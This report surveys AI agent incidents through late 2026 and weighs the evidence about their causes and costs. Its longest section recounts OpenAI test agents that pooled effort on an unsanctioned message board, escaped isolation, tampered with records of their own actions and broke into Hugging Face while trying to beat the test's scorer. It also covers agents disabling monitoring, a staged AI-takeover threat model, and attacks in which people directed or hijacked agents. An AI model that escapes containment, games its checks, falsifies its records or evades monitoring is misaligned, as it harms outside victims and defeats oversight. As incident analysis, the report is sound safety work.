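The cause is disputed. TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, first said it was unclear what had happened and doubted that an agent had acted independently. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4 then investigated and concluded that the cause was human error at Mastiff, with no AI involved. TV4 has not published evidence that would let outsiders check this, and a broadcaster may prefer a dull explanation. But the only evidence that an agent was responsible comes from unnamed sources, and someone who looked into the matter has contradicted them. The incident should not count as an agent accident unless better evidence turns up.

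### How many accidents, and which ones become public

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms from AI, gives each event a number and files the press coverage under it. The Replit deletion is incident 1152, with five reports, and AI Incident Database's *Railway API* lists PocketOS as incident 1469, with three. If the numbers follow the order of entry, the database added roughly 300 incidents in the nine months between the two. That total includes AI incidents of every kind, so it is weak evidence of how many involved agents.

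The security company Cyera used a narrower definition and counted 188 cases in which an agent did damage without an attacker. Cyera sells data protection and benefits if customers are worried, so its figure is best read as a rough indication that known accidents of this kind number in the hundreds. Neither count gives an accident rate, which would require the number of tasks that agents carried out over the same period.

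Publicity also distorts the mix of known cases, because people enjoy sharing a funny accident more than a payroll error that an accountant quietly corrects, even if the payroll error costs more. The September deletion drew more than 1,400 replies on Reddit in five days, many of them about the message in which Claude told the developer, by name, to stop and read because it had broken something. Crane put the agent's "confession" in the title of his post.

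Publicity can also exaggerate how bad an accident was or blame the wrong thing. More people see the first report that data was lost than the later news that it was recovered. One developer reported that Claude Code kept discarding unsaved work, then traced this to a bug in a tool the developer had built. Like the television story, the report was already circulating as an AI accident before the correction.

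A company that can repair an agent's damage privately has good reason to do so, because an accident can upset customers and invite lawsuits. Amazon's outage became public about two months after it happened, through four anonymous sources. Most of the publicly known victims are individuals or founders of small firms, who had less to lose by posting and sometimes needed the hosting company's help.

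To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose agents cause 950 minor accidents and 50 serious ones. If one in ten of the minor accidents becomes public but only one in 50 of the serious ones, people will hear about 95 minor accidents and one serious one. Serious accidents will then seem to make up about 1% of the total instead of 5%. The public record therefore probably makes the typical agent accident look less harmful than it is, and so makes the clumsy-agent forecast look too accurate.

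### The largest known loss

Of the accidents described here that happened outside AI companies, the one with the largest dollar loss on record was the deletion of a content-management system, the software that stores a website's pages. Crane mentions it in passing as a known case study and puts the loss at $57,000. About 1,750 losses of that size would reach the $100 million threshold, and about 17,500 would reach $1 billion. None of the accidents described here killed anyone.

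The figure is a poor estimate of the true maximum because it is second-hand and because the Kiro outage and the PocketOS deletion could each have cost more, though nobody has published their costs. Re-editing a television season may well cost more too, if an agent did cause the damage. Two much-discussed events of 2026 belong in other categories because the intrusion into Hugging Face resulted from an AI company's own testing and the theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance was a crime.

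The public record is fairly strong evidence that no agent accident at an ordinary company had cost $1 billion by early December 2026, and somewhat weaker evidence that none had cost $100 million. Companies could plausibly have concealed accidents costing hundreds of thousands of dollars, or even a few million. A very large loss is harder to hide, because customers notice when services fail and listed companies generally have to tell investors about losses big enough to affect their results. For a company the size of Amazon, though, $100 million may be too small to need its own disclosure.

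## Incidents at AI companies: the Hugging Face intrusion and the wider count

The most serious known agent incident of the period happened in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to, and OpenAI did not realise what they had done until a week after Hugging Face had shut them out. The intrusion was therefore both an accident and a loss of control. It is strong evidence that some agent failures in 2026 were serious, but nobody has published a figure for its cost.

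### The test and the early warnings

The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well a model can break into software. Each of its 898 tasks specifies a weakness in a program, which the agent has to use to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof that it got in. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards so that the results would show the models' full ability, and relied on isolation to keep the test safe. Each agent worked on its own virtual computer without direct internet access, and OpenAI did not intend the agents to contact each other.

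Many of the tasks were probably impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) cites an estimate by ExploitGym's developers that 30–40% of the programs cannot be exploited through the specified weakness. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. These made up 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with each other.

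OpenAI's technical report lists several warnings the company had before the attack. In May, agents in training began leaving notes for each other in a shared internal service, and a team at the company noticed some of this later that month. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents used the shared service so heavily that it went down. Staff then discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it.

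They took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses they knew about and restarted it from a clean copy, which also erased the notes. The leaders handling the problem did not understand how much the agents had been communicating. Testing resumed on 7 July.

### From a request for help to an attack

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on the test. Late on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for help where other agents could find it. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had exchanged over a thousand messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on this unsanctioned message board. The agents in the attack ran mostly on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent. About 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public.

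Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, and they could have passed by submitting it. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They spent the next few days trying to get past this check, which OpenAI's version of ExploitGym did not have. In the process, agents evaded their isolation and tampered with some of the records of their own actions.

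The agents probably got further by working together than any of them would have alone. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. To get findings that would help the others, some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own results. They also got in each other's way, and one complained on the message board that another was blocking its work and had ignored requests to pause.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed on the internet, and it shared them with the group. Early the next day the same agent found a way to read private files on Hugging Face's servers, and by the afternoon another agent was running its own commands there. About 700 agents joined in, including more than 90% of those already active on the board. In under 13 hours they went from a foothold on one server to administrator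 access across several groups of servers.

OpenAI first explained the attack as an attempt to steal the test's solutions, and its announcement of 21 July described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym (OpenAI, 2026). But Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of the agents already had a way to produce the answers and were mainly looking for clues about how the scorer worked. Some were looking for solutions to particular tasks, or for computers and credentials that the whole group could use.

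The evidence about motive comes from the reasoning that the models wrote as they worked. It is better evidence than the explanation the PocketOS agent gave after deleting the database, although written reasoning can still omit or misstate what drove a decision. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm," and paused, but another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline.

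### Discovery and shutdown

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents stopped simultaneously, including all the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended their runs, but do not know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. Its logs contained roughly 17,600 actions over five days. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 7,677 of them took place on 11 July.

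Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the commercial AI models the company first tried refused to analyse the attack logs, because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company instead analysed the logs with GLM-5.2, an openly available Chinese model, on its own computers.

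OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer checking whether the intruder had reached its data. OpenAI's agents were still active inside its own research systems. On 19 July they gained administrator control of a group of the company's servers, and an alert about unusual activity that day led staff to investigate. Willison (2026) highlights in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned the rest when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials its investigation had found. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the intruder had used them.

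OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July. It stopped the test, removed the accounts the agents had created and rebuilt the compromised servers. By 25 July it had ended all training and use of the research model, which it then locked away. Hugging Face closed the weaknesses, rebuilt its own affected servers and replaced the stolen credentials.

Much of this was avoidable, because OpenAI restarted the test two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal service. The attack wound down partly by luck, because its coordinators stopped before anyone at either company identified them.

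### How the investigation worked

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, the nonprofit that produced the time-horizon estimates, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. The three spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They had the messages from the main board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

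OpenAI found the first transcripts, about 285 of them, by searching for signs of the intrusion. That selection could have made the agents look more single-minded than they were. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI provided a broader set of transcripts from agents that had used the message board. To check that set, the investigators took 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that they had transcripts for the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages.

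The investigators could not read everything themselves because many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so they relied on AI agents to search and summarise them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. The investigators caught it making mistakes and judging the agents in the transcripts too charitably. They did not catch it lying, but they are not confident that they would have. Messages, transcripts and the two companies' own records support the main events well, but the more detailed estimates of what agents were trying to do are less certain.

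The scope was also narrow. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the evidence dates from 7 July or later. The investigators did not examine:

- the earlier incidents in training, or the break-in at OpenAI after 13 July
- how much of Hugging Face's system the agents compromised
- whether OpenAI's safeguards and repairs were adequate
- how training had produced the behavior, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

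OpenAI could remove non-public information before publication, though the investigators state that the report notes every removal important to their conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. The investigation is good evidence of how the agents behaved, but evidence of the damage has to come mainly from the companies involved.

### The damage and the lawsuits

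The agents got deep into Hugging Face's systems but, as far as anyone has reported, took limited data. According to OpenAI, they ran commands on 41 of the server processes that handle datasets, obtained credentials for several internal systems and downloaded four private code repositories. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that they also took one database and five customer datasets, which appeared to be related to AI tests. Agents copied some of the private test data to public pages.

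The agents could have done far more harm with that access. Many developers download models and software from Hugging Face, so an attacker who altered those files could have spread malicious code to other companies. One agent changed a private code repository and proposed the change for wider use, but the change never went into a product. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts.

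The agents also used four accounts on four other services. OpenAI reports no effect on its products or customer data. Hugging Face apologised for any disruption but reports no outage in its disclosure.

No loss figure exists for the intrusion. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power and the agents' full records, but that was a demand, not an estimate of damage. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not agreed to either request by 27 July. Delangue ruled out a lawsuit at the time, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026).

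Both companies paid for outside specialists and staff time, and OpenAI delayed its most advanced training runs. The delay may have been the largest cost, since training computers are expensive even when idle. But OpenAI has not published an estimate, and a company's decision to slow down might not count as damage by an agent in a forecasting question. No published evidence supports a claim that losses from the intrusion reached $100 million, though the possibility cannot be completely ruled out.

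State governments reacted more forcefully than Hugging Face did. In August, fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026). Later that month, Alabama issued a subpoena (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of misleading the public and calling its practices a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers the community (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from those practices. The attorney general called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles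 it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The warnings in May, June and early July support California's argument, but the court has not ruled.

According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as this month.

### What the intrusion means

Cotra published her own view the week the investigation came out and listed what she had got wrong. She had expected a handful of agents that escaped separately, had thought reports of agents leaving each other notes might be garbled, and had assumed the agents' goal was to get the test's answers. She was also surprised that the agents would sacrifice their own results for the group and that they put so much effort into falsifying records.

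Compared with the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier, Cotra wrote, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. This is a judgment about how far agents' behavior had moved, and does not mean that she puts the probability of a takeover above 50%. Her argument has several steps:

1. After another jump of the same size in scale, cooperation and deception, agents might try to keep a hidden group of agents running inside an AI company.
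2. That group could recruit newer and more capable models and weaken the systems meant to detect it.
3. The company would meanwhile hand more of its work to AI, until the hidden group controlled the development of future models.
4. By then, governments and armed forces might depend on those models.

Cotra expects agents to be capable of the first step within about six months, or by around the end of February 2027. That part of the forecast is too recent to grade. The later steps are much more speculative because they require agents to keep a shared aim across several generations of models without their developers noticing.

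Others think the incident was mainly a failure of containment. Experts quoted in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) blamed preventable weaknesses in test environments that people had built. OpenAI had also removed safeguards on purpose, told the agents to hack something and given some of them impossible tasks. On this view, the agents were trying to get a good test score and were not planning to escape human control. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that some people at OpenAI see the incident as a one-off, partly because the testing was unusual and involved an unreleased model.

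Good evidence supports the narrow motive. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) notes that the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive people, as opposed to the automated scorer. When Hugging Face cancelled their access, some of the remaining agents decided to wait for it to come back.

The agents' motive was narrow, but they still took over parts of Hugging Face's systems on the chance that something there would help, though the company had no role in scoring the test. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* objects to playing the incident down, since it was the first publicly known case of AI agents planning and carrying out such an attack by themselves. Blaming weak containment is also less reassuring than it sounds, because OpenAI had just repaired the containment and believed it was good enough.

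The two sides agree on most of the facts but disagree about what more capable agents would do. Cotra expects their aims to become broader and better hidden, while the other side expects better test environments to solve most of the problem. The investigation cannot settle this because it did not cover how the behavior arose in training. It is strong evidence that agents could break into a well-defended company, but much weaker evidence that they were halfway to a takeover.

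The incident is also hard to classify as either a case of clumsy agents or an early disaster. The agents were skilled enough to find previously unknown weaknesses, but they attacked another company because they had misunderstood how OpenAI would grade their test. It is also unclear whether an intrusion with no deaths and no known loss contradicts *AI 2027*, which expected no extreme incidents.

### Other agents that left their tests

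It became harder to argue that the intrusion was a one-off as AI companies checked their records. Anthropic reviewed its tests after OpenAI's announcement and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three companies, according to Digital Trends' *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI were caught breaking the rules again*. Like OpenAI's models, they had reduced safeguards and were trying to complete security tests. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that both companies later disclosed more misbehavior and put much of the blame on small operational mistakes and tasks that were too hard or impossible.

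The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had the same problem. It recorded 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet in 122 test runs, ranging from hacking a website to tricking real people online. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

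Much of the reported behavior of OpenAI's agents was less serious. Fortune (2026) describes agents making nearly 30 edits to a high school teacher's chemistry wiki, leaving links to help each other with tasks. Others requested one Vanderbilt University news page tens of thousands of times, which left a user's access key in a log that anyone could read.

Some of the September disclosures were worse. Mills lists 53 ChatGPT user images that agents leaked online, a breach of an Australian government website and attempts to hack US government sites. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models that month. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face intrusion was still the most severe incident the company had seen.

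### Why one count is 44 and another is tens of thousands

METR's public list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, contains 44 cases in which an agent deliberately acted against its user's intentions. METR found 18 in its own tests and 24 in public documents, including 21 from Anthropic's reports on its models. Companies shared the other two anonymously. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* gives the same total for METR's risk report of May 2026, so the list apparently does not include the events of July.

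METR selected these cases and did not try to count every incident. It found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests but included only the most interesting incidents. It also left out tests designed to provoke bad behavior. Companies that publish detailed reports supply more of the cases, so Anthropic's large share is poor evidence that its agents behave worse than other companies' agents.

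The list is more useful for judging how serious the known cases were. In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent both exceeded its task and engaged in some form of deception. No agent effectively disabled its monitoring or erased the evidence, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all 44. That finding may be out of date. Boone reports that, according to California's complaint, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

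The much larger number comes from Mills, who cited unnamed sources in reporting on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes. An episode is any case in which a model did something that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as trying to get out of a test environment or avoid a monitor. The total includes failed attempts and some episodes from tests in which the companies were trying to make the models misbehave.

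A large total is unsurprising given how many tests the companies run. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to leave its test environment in 1.5% of runs of a test where leaving was the only way to complete the task. At that rate, a million similar runs would produce 15,000 attempts.

The count depends on the unit as much as on the definition of an incident. The Hugging Face intrusion was one incident, but a headline could instead cite the about 700 agents that took part or the some 17,600 actions that Hugging Face logged.

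| Total | What it counts | How a case gets in |
|---|---|---|
| 44, METR | Incidents in which an agent clearly and deliberately acted against its user's intentions | METR selected cases with enough detail and excluded tests designed to provoke misbehavior |
| 19, AI Security Institute | Unauthorised actions on the live internet | The institute found them in 122 of its own test runs |
| Tens of thousands, Mills | Episodes in which a model took a problematic step | The companies and researchers found them in tests and real use, including failed attempts |

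None of these totals measures damage. METR scores its cases for how far the agent exceeded its task and how much it deceived people, but not for losses. Most of the tens of thousands of episodes are not known to have caused real-world harm, according to Mills's sources. There are roughly 20 outside victims in company statements and news reports, all organisations or websites, and many suffered little more than unwanted edits or the use of one account. That number will probably grow, because the companies had not finished their reviews in September and many of the episodes were not yet public.

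## Attacks in which people directed or hijacked agents

The largest loss connected with an AI tool by early December 2026 was the theft of about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, on 29 October. The hackers used one of the company's own AI tools, though it probably played only a small part. The loss was about 110,000 times the largest accidental loss with a published figure, the $57,000 website deletion. Spies and criminals also directed agents of their own, first in an espionage campaign in 2025 and then much more widely in autumn 2026, but nobody has published a total for the damage.

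### The Binance theft

An exchange keeps some of its cryptocurrency in hot wallets, which stay online so that it can pay out withdrawals quickly. Only a limited number of Binance's engineers have direct access to its hot wallets. The hackers spent months working their way to those engineers, according to the company's report, as summarised by Reuters (*Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack*, The Korea Times, 2026).

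In June, an employee on the wallet team downloaded a tool that the hackers had tampered with. Binance found out, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the breach had already exposed who worked on the team. In September, a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, went through a fake recruitment process. Claims Journal's *Binance Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews in $6.3 Billion Heist* (2026) describes an interview with the supposed chief executive of a nonexistent company and a test assignment containing malicious code.

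On 20 October, the hackers used a compromised computer and an internal Binance AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' computers. Nine days later, they used one developer's computer and the other's stolen credentials to launch the theft. They moved 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP in four minutes, then took bitcoin and other currencies. Binance suspended withdrawals, but some transfers still went through, the last nearly four hours after the first.

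The FBI blamed North Korea two days later. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the US Secret Service agreed and that both agencies named the North Korean hacking group TraderTraitor. The analytics company TRM Labs reached the same conclusion in *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance* (2026). North Korea denies responsibility. Tracing the money cannot by itself prove who stole it, because public records of cryptocurrency transfers show where funds went but not who controls each wallet.

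TRM Labs estimates the total stolen at $6.36 billion, and Elliptic, another analytics company, at $6.43 billion. Binance and other companies froze about $2.85 billion of that, so the loss would fall to roughly $3.5 billion if Binance recovered all of the frozen money. Binance has promised to cover the loss itself and had nearly replaced the stolen currency within a week, using its own money and two insurance funds. Customers also withdrew a net $3.6 billion after the theft, but that was their own money and isn't part of the loss.

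### Whether AI was the new element

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues that the only new part of the attack was the use of the victim's own AI. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he lists the other steps, including the fake recruiter, the malicious file and the reused credentials, and says "None of it required a model." He says security experts have spent years asking what hackers could do with AI and have paid much less attention to the AI that companies install themselves. His company sells a system for detecting suspicious activity on video calls, so it benefits from attention to fake interviews. But the published timeline supports him, since the other steps he lists were all familiar kinds of attack.

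Binance's leaders give AI a larger role. Richard Teng, its co-chief executive, included "AI techniques" in a list of the attackers' methods. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, told Yahoo Finance that AI is "making hacking so much easier" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack*, 2026). Zhao could be right about hacking in general even if AI made little difference to this theft. Having just lost billions, Binance also has a reason to stress how advanced the attack was.

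Some commentary went further than the evidence. *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026) blames employees who wrote software by giving instructions to an AI. The Reuters and Bloomberg accounts of the same company report do not mention this. They describe a tampered download and a coding assignment from a fake employer, either of which could have fooled an engineer who never used AI.

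A day before Binance published its findings, the South Korean lawyer Lee Kwang-wook acknowledged in *사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까* (2026) that nobody had confirmed any use of AI. Lee still thought the hackers had probably used an AI hacking tool, because they had broken into one of the world's best exchanges. This reasoning is weak because skilled people were robbing exchanges long before AI could help much.

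The speed of the laundering raised similar suspicions. Van Rooyen (2026), in *Binance hackers using automated laundering 'never seen before'*, reports that the analytics company Chainalysis had not seen automation like it before. Elliptic counted more than 40,000 transactions through about 12,000 wallets in under four days, according to Radar Digital's *Binance* (2026). But the transfers came at regular intervals and in preset amounts, and the software kept repeating failed operations, which are signs of an ordinary program following fixed rules. Elliptic's Tom Robinson wrote that "nothing we have seen demonstrates an AI agent making decisions". The two companies' findings are compatible, because laundering can be automated on a new scale without an agent.

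### How much of the loss to put down to the tool

It is unclear whether the tool was an agent, because neither Reuters nor Segal describes what it could do. If it ran commands on engineers' computers, it was a hijacked agent in the sense used here. If it only searched internal documents and answered questions, the hackers got information from a chatbot and carried out the rest of the attack themselves.

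It is also unclear whether the hackers needed the hijacked AI tool for the theft. They already controlled an engineer's computer before they used it, and had been collecting information about the wallet team since June. They had also succeeded by other means before. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor for the theft of about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, which also began with a developer's compromised computer. Public accounts of that theft don't mention a hijacked AI tool.

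However, a slower route might have failed. Binance had caught the June breach, and it reports detecting and preventing 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026. If the tool saved the hackers several weeks or let them avoid some conspicuous activity, it may have kept them from getting caught.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on this judgment. If *q* is the probability that the hackers would have carried out the same theft without the tool, then

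expected loss due to the tool = (1 − *q*) × $6.3 billion.

| Chance of the same theft without the tool | Expected loss due to the tool |
|---|---|
| 99% | $63 million |
| 90% | $630 million |
| 50% | $3.15 billion |

These probabilities are illustrative, because nobody outside the investigation has the evidence to estimate *q* well. The expected loss attributed to the tool exceeds $100 million if *q* is below about 98%, and $1 billion if it is below about 84%. So even someone who thinks the tool made little difference could attribute a very large expected loss to it.

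The $630 million in the second case is an average over two possibilities, not the damage the tool caused. Either the hackers would have succeeded without the tool, and it added nothing to the loss, or they would have failed without it, and it was necessary for all $6.3 billion. Someone deciding whether an AI caused a particular disaster has to choose between these possibilities, which is one reason a prediction market's rules may give a different answer from this calculation.

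The shares also need not add up to 100%. Suppose the theft would have failed if the fake interview, the stolen credentials or the AI tool had been missing. Each was then necessary for the full $6.3 billion, and it would be as accurate to blame the interview in a headline as to blame AI.

On the published evidence, the theft would probably have worked without the tool, though perhaps later. It is therefore strong evidence that AI tools inside companies give attackers another way in, but weak evidence that agents themselves caused a multibillion-dollar disaster. The theft also bears on the disagreement over permissions, in which Lee argues that a company remains responsible when someone hijacks its AI assistant, and that the main protection is to limit what the assistant can access. Cabral (2026) reports in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* that Binance has since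 rebuilt systems and retired the affected engineers' credentials.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

An agent did far more of the work in an operation that Anthropic discovered in mid-September 2025 and disclosed that November. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group directed Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic closed the group's accounts, warned the organisations and informed the authorities.

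Anthropic estimates that the agent did 80–90% of the hands-on work. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation, such as whether to go ahead with a break-in and which data to take. At its busiest, the agent made thousands of requests, often several per second, faster than human hackers could have managed.

The agent was also unreliable, often exaggerating its findings and sometimes making things up. It reported obtaining credentials that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. The group therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Replit's agent had also invented data, but Claude Code's mistakes misled the attackers using it and probably protected some of the victims.

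Several outside researchers doubted that the campaign was as significant as Anthropic suggested. *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (Goodin, Ars Technica, 2025) points to the low success rate and the attackers' reliance on widely available hacking software. Anthropic published few technical details that would let others check its account. It had the best view of the agent's activity because the work ran through its service, but it also sells the model and promotes it for cyber defence.

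The 80–90% figure measures how much of the labour the agent did, and an agent can do 90% of the labour while people make every decision that determines the harm. Without the agent, the spies might have attacked fewer organisations by hand and still broken into the same few, so the figure doesn't imply that they would have achieved only a tenth as much.

Even so, the campaign is better evidence than the Binance theft of what a directed agent can do, because the agent's role is much clearer. Ten months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to, which made it less certain that such attacks need human direction. The harm from the espionage is harder to judge, because stolen secrets rarely have a market price and neither Anthropic nor the victims have given a figure.

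### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

By autumn 2026, AI-assisted attacks had become common enough for governments to issue general warnings. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in them since September. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) describes attackers who combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agency found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but were not a new kind of attack. It thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

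AI can make attacks much faster. Lee cites a case Google disclosed in September, in which an intruder used AI to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of credentials in under six hours. Attackers working at that speed can try many more targets, so weakly protected organisations are more likely to suffer an attack even if the best-protected ones remain safe.

Japan has the clearest numbers. Its privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The daily rate rose more than sevenfold, from fewer than seven reports to about 52. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but exactly how many is uncertain. A single flaw in widely used software can also lead many companies to report breaches at once, so the increase does not directly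 measure AI's contribution.

On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October (Newsweek, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*, 2026). A successful attack on services such as power and water could do much more harm than the theft of a customer list. But the warning concerns targeting, which does not establish that any services were disrupted.

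Losses from cryptocurrency thefts are easier to measure. *Crypto industry hit by three or four hacks a day* (Ingham, 2026) reports that Zhao told the Oxford Union, a debating society, that the industry suffers three or four hacks a day as AI helps attackers. Secret Network, a privacy-focused blockchain, suffered one of the few smaller thefts with both a reported AI link and a known loss. OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Forces Secret Network Migration to Arbitrum* (2026), a machine-written summary of press coverage, puts the loss at $4.7 million and says that AI helped the thieves exploit old code. It would take more than 20 thefts of that size to reach $100 million, though they could add up quickly at the rate Zhao describes.

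There is fairly strong evidence that attacks became more frequent, but little good evidence about the total damage they caused. The early-disaster forecasts mostly concern single large events, so many moderate losses would not confirm them, even if their combined damage exceeded that of one large event.

| Event | Who intended the harm | What the AI did | Known loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | A group that Anthropic links to the Chinese state | An agent did an estimated 80–90% of the hands-on work, with errors | No dollar figure; a small number of break-ins |
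| Secret Network theft, reported July 2026 | Unidentified thieves | AI tools reportedly helped exploit old code | $4.7 million |
| Binance theft, October 2026 | Hackers whom the FBI links to North Korea | Binance's own AI tool helped them reach two developers' computers; it may not have been an agent | About $6.3 billion, of which about $2.85 billion is frozen |
| Wider rise in attacks, autumn 2026 | Many separate attackers | AI made familiar attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent | No published total |

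## Scenario forecasts: AI 2027, its critics and its alternatives

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, correctly predicted that agents would be clumsy, but its chapters for 2026 contain nothing like the break-in at Hugging Face. Two people who responded to the scenario expected more trouble from rogue agents, meaning AI systems that act outside anyone's control. Max Harms, in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, was right to expect more trouble but set his examples in 2027. Alvin Ånestrand's *Rogue Replication Timeline* (2025) predicted about 100,000 self-copying AIs at large by November 2026, but there is no sign that they exist.

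### Why a scenario is hard to grade

A scenario forecast tells one story about the future, with dates and details, but without a probability for each event. The *AI 2027* team wrote theirs one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a hypothetical crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people. They chose to write a scenario because readers can compare a concrete story with events, while many claims about the future are too vague to check.

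A scenario forecast is unlikely to come true in full, even if every step is a good guess. A story with ten independent steps, each 80% likely, has an 11% chance of being entirely right (0.8^10). One wrong detail is therefore weak evidence against the forecaster.

The scenario is also faster than its authors expected. When they published it, they considered 2027 the most likely year for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people can, but their median dates were later. The blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario in livelier prose, suggests in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that events had about a four in five chance of moving more slowly.

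AI 2027 describes its forecast through the end of 2026 as "substantially more grounded" than the rest, because that part mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. The chapters for 2025 and 2026 are therefore the fairest to grade.

### What AI 2027 expected of agents

In the chapter for mid-2025, companies advertise agents as personal assistants. These agents can order a burrito or add up a month's spending in a spreadsheet, and they check with the user before buying anything, but they struggle to catch on. The best ones cost hundreds of dollars a month. Coding and research agents get less public attention but do better, and many companies find uses for agents despite their mistakes.

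In the scenario, the leading agent by early 2026 is Agent-1, from a fictional company called OpenBrain. It solves well-specified coding problems very quickly but does badly at even simple long tasks, such as beating a video game it hasn't played before. AI 2027 compares it to "a scatterbrained employee who thrives under careful management".

Both descriptions fit the test results, because the best agents of early 2026 could sometimes finish very long jobs but were reliable only on much shorter ones.

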